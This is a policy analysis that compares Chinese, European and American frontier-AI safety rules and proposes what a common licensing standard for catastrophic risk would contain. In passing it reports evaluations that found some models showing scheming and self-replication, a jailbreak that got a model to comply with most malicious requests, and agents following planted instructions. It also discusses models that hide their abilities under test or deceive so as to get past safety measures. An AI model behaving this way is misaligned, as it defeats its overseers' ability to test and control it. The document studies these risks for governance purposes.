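Parts of the framework do become rules. Only four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Geopolitechs sees this as the CAC's deliberate method. After its rules on generative AI, the regulator became slow to issue new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

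The binding rules that have followed deal mostly with more immediate problems. Labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules drove enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors. The revised Cybersecurity Law also has a clause on AI.

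Several other measures come closer to catastrophic risk but are at an earlier stage:

- **Grading.** Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard for grading the risks of AI applications. The subject was on its list of priorities in April 2026, and a draft followed in July.
- **Agents.** A major standards body published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. TC260's planned mandatory standard for agents would cover emergency shutdown.
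- **Benchmark.** The industry ministry has a safety benchmark, though a benchmark only measures and does not by itself oblige anyone to act on the result.
- **Life-cycle standards.** On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to deployment. The press reports collected in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) give no timetable.

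Standards that begin at development could matter most for licensing because, unlike filing, they could cover a dangerous model that stays inside the laboratory. To do so, they would have to be binding and include dangerous capabilities, and neither is certain yet.

### What developers and laboratories do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. These commitments are sensible, but they contain no capability threshold, so a company could keep all of them and still release a model that its own testers had found dangerous.

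The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, after which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. To decide whether a model has crossed either line, assessors consider the setting in which people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

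The laboratory then applied these lines to recent Chinese and foreign models in a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested seven areas:

| Area | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
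| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Testers could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line |
| Collusion between AI systems | No model crossed the red line |

No model crossed a red line in any area. The biological and chemical result is weaker than it looks, because the testers said only that they could not rule out a danger, and that any firmer claim would need more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

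These results are also out of date. Concordia AI now runs a platform that monitors frontier models continuously, and its updates in AI Safety in China are less reassuring. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. AI Safety in China also reports that a state-affiliated think tank separately tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

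Some companies appear to be responding. In the autumn of 2026 the newsletter reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release for the model GLM-5.3, and steps to curb the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. These measures are voluntary, as is the Shanghai framework.

The Shanghai laboratory can, however, influence official standards through its director Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. A common licensing standard would depend partly on such recognition, because without it a licensee would have to repeat every test in every country.

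### Does the leadership mean it?

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

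The essay is good evidence that the party now considers such warnings acceptable, since *Qiushi* explains the party's thinking to its own officials. It is weaker evidence of what the leadership intends to do, because an essay is not a policy decision and this one was about global governance, where China wants a larger role and a threat to all of humanity helps to justify one.

Version 3.0 had already included a warning about self-acceleration two months earlier. In the same month as that version, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week and not at the United Nations a week later.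 Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event, but this time President Xi was about to visit Washington, so it may have been timed for both domestic and foreign audiences.

Other evidence suggests that catastrophic risk is not a high priority in China. When American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The think tank that tested the coding models accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an escape was unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts and industry people were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, filing, content compliance and copyright.

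The foreign ministry's remark is weaker evidence that China dismisses catastrophic risk than it first appears. The ministry was rejecting a slowdown, and a country whose best models are some months behind America's could believe in the danger and still refuse to lock in that gap. The think tank's ranking is stronger evidence, although it predates both version 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay.

Withholding a popular model takes more commitment than issuing a warning, because it loses the company money and may weaken the country's position in the AI race. China has already shown that it will keep a chatbot offline over its answers about politics. If the grading standard or the life-cycle standards ever force a Chinese developer to withhold a model because it could help someone make a weapon or could resist shutdown, that will be much better evidence of the leadership's priorities than anything published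 in *Qiushi*.

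## What do American and European frameworks count as safety?

American and European rules for frontier AI start with dangers that the Chinese filing test leaves out, such as help with weapons and loss of control. Under these rules, developers mostly manage these dangers themselves and publish how they do it. Western governments also bring other concerns into AI policy: the EU includes fundamental rights, while the US government has objected to "woke" models and tested Chinese models for Communist Party narratives.

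### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act does not specify how. Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code of Practice to provide a method, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

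The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that applies to these models, names four risks that a provider must always assess:

- **CBRN.** The model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier, for instance by lowering the skill an attacker needs.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
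- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

TC260's framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the two documents address largely the same catastrophic risks. Manipulation is a harder case because it can overlap with political persuasion.

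The provider estimates how likely and severe each risk is, decides whether that level is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. CSET notes that it must repeat this until every identified risk is acceptable. The provider must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release. Unlike a Chinese developer waiting for a filing number, it can then launch without anyone's approval.

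The Commission can step in afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing a model itself, and restricting or recalling it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer may accept rules on catastrophic risk while rejecting the rest of a government's AI agenda.

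### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk in numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

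- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under California's SB 53, an incident must both meet a harm threshold and involve one of three kinds of conduct, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, lists the thresholds and the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough, and Brookings's summary counts only deaths.

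The definition is therefore narrower than it first looks. If a criminal gang uses a model to attack a power company and causes $2 billion in damage, SB 53 probably doesn't cover the attack if a person directed the model throughout. It does cover the same attack if the gang lets an AI agent carry it out on its own. The European code covers both cases because its test is whether a model enables a large cyberattack, whoever is in charge. Negotiators who agreed to cover "catastrophic cyber risk" would still have to choose between these two definitions.

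California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European figure. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group Brookings estimates at about five to eight companies. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Reportable incidents can include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally, which the Chinese filing procedure does not cover. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

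New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and agreed with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

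Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act now uses California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

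New York kept two features that California lacks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state could become stricter without passing another law.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

These laws depend heavily on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. A framework usually ties each capability threshold to safeguards of a certain strength, in an "if-then" form.

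Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. This help is measured against the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's chatbot already gives the same help.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it can easily repeat on many versions of a model. It can follow these with slower tests, such as having biologists probe the model or comparing what people can do with and without it. Staff write up the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, a second report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides whether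 to release the model, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

In July 2025 OpenAI applied the "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked them for dangerous content and could block the answer. OpenAI could also suspend users who kept seeking dangerous content.

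A second threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could develop one from start to finish without human help. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

This procedure is far better suited to finding a dangerous model than a bank of 2,000 questions with a 90% pass mark, but it relies much more on judgement. Two competent assessors could look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". The company makes the final decision, and it has a financial interest in deciding that the help was not meaningful.

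### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much these frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

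The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a score of 34% does not measure how safe a company is. A careful company with a vague document would score badly, and one that ignored its detailed document would score well. They also admit that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark is demanding and comes from earlier work by their own organisation, SaferAI, so another team might have produced higher scores. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it consists of promises that at least one competitor has made.

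Two of their findings are directly relevant to licensing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Measures against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and companies typically described research they hoped to do. A licence can't require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, even though Chinese and Western documents both name loss of control as a danger.

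Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses are understandable for a company acting alone, but Stelling and colleagues warn that they could weaken standards across the industry. That risk is one of the better arguments for a common licensing standard, since a company would have less excuse to relax its safeguards if its rivals had to keep theirs.

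The laws may even encourage vagueness. SB 53 allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A cautious lawyer would probably prefer a promise to "consider" pausing development over a promise to pause when a model reaches a stated score, because the vaguer promise is harder to break and harder to check.

### Rights in Brussels, voluntary promises in Washington

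The European code requires providers to look beyond its four named risks for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. Its examples include harm to democratic processes. Early drafts put infringement of fundamental rights on the list of named risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the final version does not. It is therefore not a risk that every provider must assess, but a provider that finds a systemic risk to fundamental rights must still deal with it.

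A European official would not see this as mixing politics with safety. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, the Commission grouped risks to "fundamental rights and safety" and listed chemical weapons and loss of control as examples. A large model that systematically discriminated against an ethnic group could harm millions of people without killing anyone. That may be a good reason to regulate the model, but the harm would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

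In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary risk management framework. The plan also supported work on national security risks from frontier models, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The administration therefore accepted catastrophic risks as part of AI safety while trying to remove other topics that many European regulators would keep.

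Congress has not turned that part into a binding law on frontier safety. In September 2025, senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Amodei has also called for mandatory testing, while OpenAI's proposed framework concentrates on overriding state laws.

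A White House executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself, so both remain important, but a foreign negotiator would be taking a risk by treating them as the settled American position.

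On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards include independent audits and protections against models accidentally gaining access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that supporters called the pact "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, less generously described the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

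Technical work continues at NIST, which is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The draft uses "SI" because Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's newest notices call CAISI "CAISSI" for the same reason. Translators of safety documents now have to account for this American term as well as the Chinese *anquan*.

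### The order against "woke AI"

The American policy closest to a Chinese content rule is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

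The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology to keep out. It objects to image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures and to a chatbot that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. Its second principle calls for neutrality, but every example of bias it gives comes from the political left.

The division between China and the West is not much help in understanding how governments treat discrimination, because the European approach seems closer to China's than to the American one. China's filing test lists nine kinds of discrimination, and the European code treats serious threats to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk. American officials worry that developers will overcorrect. If a company adjusted its model to produce fewer stereotypes about women, Chinese and European officials might both count this as a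 safety improvement, while an American procurement officer might ask whether the company had introduced an ideological judgement.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply the order by asking suppliers for documents about a model, such as its acceptable-use policy and a summary of its training and limits, and by putting the two principles into contracts. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. There is no bank of test questions or pass mark, which makes the order less intrusive than the Chinese standard but gives suppliers less idea of what would count as a breach.

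### Testing Chinese models for party narratives

The Action Plan also required CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The first report appeared on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

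For the political part, CAISI put together 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Evaluators checked how often the answers repeated party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. Overall, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models.

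The underlying percentages are less dramatic. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. Its rate was therefore about twice theirs in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese. An English-speaking user would have seen fairly little propaganda.

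The same report contained results that matter much more for catastrophic risk. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. NIST's announcement presented these results and the party narratives together as reasons to distrust Chinese AI. A licensing standard would have to separate them, because repeating the official line on Taiwan and helping someone write malware call for different tests and different consequences.

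CAISI repeated the political test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions, and published the results in December 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. The difference between languages suggests that some of the censorship depends on the audience, although differences in training data might produce a similar pattern.

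The 2026 evaluations were quite different. In May, CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro covering ability and cost. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but had no section on censorship. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused a task that involved developing a working exploit. The model also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber abilities.

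In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda, and asked whether it would test future models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. He called the missing results a gap in assessing the "safety" of Chinese AI. Concern about foreign political content therefore extends beyond the Trump administration, and the word "safety" can include it in English too.

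Whatever the reason for the change, the GLM-5.2 report is much closer to what a standard limited to catastrophic risks would require. It also shows that CAISI can assess a Chinese model's dangerous abilities without scoring the politics of its answers.

Other organisations still run political tests. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) describes hundreds of questions that the testing company Vals AI put to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. Some Chinese models criticised their government, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered a plain "yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* expresses more concern. It found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in the models, and that the AI Act would let Europeans encounter this material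 without knowing its source.

These tests have their own political assumptions. Vals AI's criteria for a pro-China answer include describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". That definition is honest and reasonable for a Western buyer, but a Chinese regulator could not accept it as a neutral measure of safety.

### How far the parallel with China goes

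Chinese and American officials both examine what models tell people about politics, though their tests have very different consequences. Both use terms that are hard to define, such as China's "harming the national image" and America's "ideological dogma", which leaves officials a good deal of discretion. A developer could also fail one government's test because it passed the other's, since CAISI counted against DeepSeek some of the answers about Taiwan that Beijing wants.

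| | Chinese filing | "Woke AI" order | CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depends on the result | Offering a service to the public | Selling a language model to federal agencies | Nothing directly |
| Political scope | Broad, including subversion, separatism and the national image | Ideological judgements that developers build in on purpose | Party narratives in Chinese models |
| Possible consequence | No launch, or fines and removal for an unfiled service | Loss of a contract and removal costs | Bad publicity and fewer buyers |
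| Review | Courts under Communist Party leadership | Contract claims and constitutional challenges in independent courts | No ruling to appeal |

The most important difference is that an American company that ignores the "woke AI" order can still sell its chatbot to everyone except the federal government, while a Chinese company that fails the filing test can't legally offer its chatbot to the Chinese public at all. The American order states that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

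Federal purchasing rules can still affect the models that other customers use, because the government is a very large customer and a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everybody instead of maintaining a separate version for officials. American courts place some limit on this influence. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that controlled what organisations said outside the programme the government was paying for. A developer could try a similar argument if an agency demanded changes to its public chatbot, but it might fail because a software contract is not the same as a grant.

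Chinese developers face a harsher version of the American approach. In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report in which the Republican chairs of two committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would exclude a model because of its origin, however well it did on a safety test, so a Chinese licensee could reasonably ask what it would gain by passing one.

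The distinction between purchase and release has also weakened since June 2026, when the administration began holding back American frontier models. The stated concern was dangerous capabilities, and there is no good evidence that officials have blocked a model over its political answers. But ARI complained that officials don't specify their criteria. A developer whose model is held back could sue, which is a real advantage over its Chinese counterpart, but it would struggle to prove a political motive without a written standard to compare the decision with.

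## What would a licensing standard limited to catastrophic risk contain?

A licensing standard limited to catastrophic risk would leave every other requirement to national law. Chinese, American and European documents already contain material for most parts of such a standard, but whether a drafter could combine that material depends on how much the documents agree.

### How far the documents overlap

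In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or method of regulation discussed, which produced 430 quotations, 241 from China and 189 from the United States. Two researchers separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, then settled their disagreements through discussion.

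Agreement was "strong" on only two risks, which were unreliable systems and too little information for users about how systems work. It was "weak" only on privacy and "moderate" on every other risk, including "dangerous capabilities", the category that contains catastrophic risk. Agreement was lower on remedies. It was moderate on licensing, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on risk assessments, disclosure and liability.

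The single grade for dangerous capabilities covers very different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on CBRN weapons, although the Chinese documents mentioned them less and tended to treat them as forbidden content. For example, a benchmark from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. The two sets of documents overlapped somewhat on cyberattacks. A few Chinese documents mentioned models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but many more American ones did. The Chinese documents rarely treated mass persuasion as a dangerous capability.

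These grades are more than two years old. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024, before TC260 had published any version of its Framework, and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that best expressed the American position on loss of control. President Trump has since rescinded that order, and China has probably moved closer to the position it expressed. The grades also rest on the researchers' judgement, without a formal measure of how often the coders agreed.

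TC260, by contrast, once included catastrophic risks in the document that companies use for filing, but left them out of the 2025 standard that replaced it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a passage from TC260's early requirements for generative AI that told providers to be cautious with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The requirements also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that a later draft removed this. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks in the 2025 standard.

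Wasil and Durgin's survey is useful mainly as history. They collected public statements by prominent scientists, officials and politicians and found people in both countries who worried about intelligence explosions and AI escaping human control. They looked only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so the survey can't show how common the worry was.

### Five risks in four texts

The table compares how the current documents treat the risks that a catastrophic-only standard might cover. "Required" means a developer bound by the document must address the risk. "Advised" means the document raises the risk without binding anyone. "Absent" means the document does not name the risk separately.

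| Risk domain | GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260 Framework, up to 3.0 | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Absent | Advised | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Absent | Advised | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Absent | Advised | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Advised | Required | Absent |
| Automated AI research | Absent | Advised | Absent | Absent |

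Some of these entries are generous. The European code binds only the companies that sign it. TC260 set out its advice on CBRN weapons in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Framework. In version 3.0, it warns of emotional dependence and manipulation among users of companion and care robots, which is a much smaller problem than a model that sways a whole population. TC260's entry for automated AI research is based on the preface's warning about recursively self-improving AI.

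No risk is "required" on both the Chinese and the Western side. The risks in the first three rows come closest and would make a sensible core for a common standard. But China would have to turn advice into law to adopt them, while Europe would mostly be restating existing duties.

### Which models and which dangers

A standard must first define the models it covers. The easiest measure is the computing power used in training, but existing thresholds differ. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered by the EU's AI Act but not by California's SB 53. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests a band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. But a licence needs a single number, and this band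 is wide enough that two governments could disagree about most borderline models.

GCSP also reports that TC260 has a tier for advanced systems near 10^26, but the grading principle in TC260's version 3.0 gives no figure for computing power. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found no agreement among experts on what role computing thresholds should play. These thresholds are easy to check but are a weak indicator of what a model can do. Since American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips, a high threshold would probably cover more American models than Chinese ones.

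A workable clause might cover every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any smaller model that does nearly as well on a short set of screening tests, though no existing text supplies those tests. It would need a separate threshold for specialised biology models. The rescinded Biden order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The clause should also cover models that developers use only internally, as SB 53 does.

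The drafter could take CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control from the European code's list of dangers. Automated AI research could come under loss of control, because the main worry about it is that AI will change AI faster than people can follow. Google set a precedent by merging misalignment and AI research into one risk domain, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 update.

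Whether the standard should cover harmful manipulation is less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for it and for the other three European risks, so at least one American company already plans around the European list. But SB 53 leaves manipulation out, and it is the domain most likely to bring arguments about political speech back into the standard. A first version would be easier to negotiate without it.

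### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

The next part would set capability thresholds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines resemble OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels closely enough that a drafter could adopt the two-step structure almost unchanged.

The drafter would have no set of agreed numbers to copy. The standard would need a definition of "meaningful" help to a novice that two laboratories would apply in the same way, for instance a given increase in the share of realistic planning tasks that novices complete. The baseline for comparison should also stay fixed, as OpenAI's is at the tools available in 2021, because otherwise every dangerous release would make the next one look more acceptable.

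Companies should not be the only ones to measure the risks of their models. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warned that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or by accident, and so stay below a threshold, and that current methods make it hard to tell when a model has crossed one.

Both sides can contribute to the evaluations. China's filing procedure gives officials test accounts without the developer's extra content filters, and biologists and cyber specialists need the same kind of access to find out what a model can do. The combination of company self-assessment, outside verification and official spot checks that Li Yangchun describes would also suit a licence. He told 央广网 that testers should keep changing the content and scenarios of tests as the technology develops. Western institutions have more experience with the tests themselves.

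Both sides would have to strengthen external testing of models. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents favoured third-party testing, while Chinese ones treated it more as an option for companies that lacked the staff to do their own. American federal law is no stronger. GCSP reports that under Trump's executive order of June 2026, agencies are to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, although the administration was holding back models that same month, which is inconsistent with its stated policy. The standard would also need a rule for models that recognise a test and hide their abilities. TC260 has described this problem, but nobody knows how to rule it out.

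The European code supplies the basic procedure for safeguards but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A common standard could require the safeguards to withstand attack by an independent team for a set number of hours.

Open-weight models need a different rule. TC260 notes that other people can remove or weaken the safeguards in an open model, and that the developer can't repair every copy at once. The licensee should therefore have to show that an open-weight model stays below the threshold with no safeguards.

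Safeguards against loss of control are the least mature. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes modest conditions for companies whose AI agents do much of their AI research. Developers should still thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect an agent that misuses computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run or researching weapons. An inspector could check whether a detection tool exists and catches a planted violation, but it would be much harder to check whether developers thoroughly understand their systems' training and testing.

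### Weights, incidents and suspension

Anyone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can use the model without following its licence conditions, so the standard has to require developers to protect them. This may be the easiest technical requirement to agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about theft on both sides, including in a security report by the Chinese company Tencent. GB/T 45654 already requires developers to keep training systems separate from public services, and TC260 lists stolen weights among the dangers of flawed computing infrastructure. The two sides still need a common level of protection, such as resistance to a well-funded criminal group. Requiring resistance to a rival government's spies would be more useful, but governments may be reluctant to write that into the standard because it would hinder their own spies.

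New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is a reasonable starting point. GCSP proposes the same deadline and a list of what to report: stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. The list is good, but "behaviour outside intended limits" would cover thousands of trivial faults a day unless the standard also set a minimum severity.

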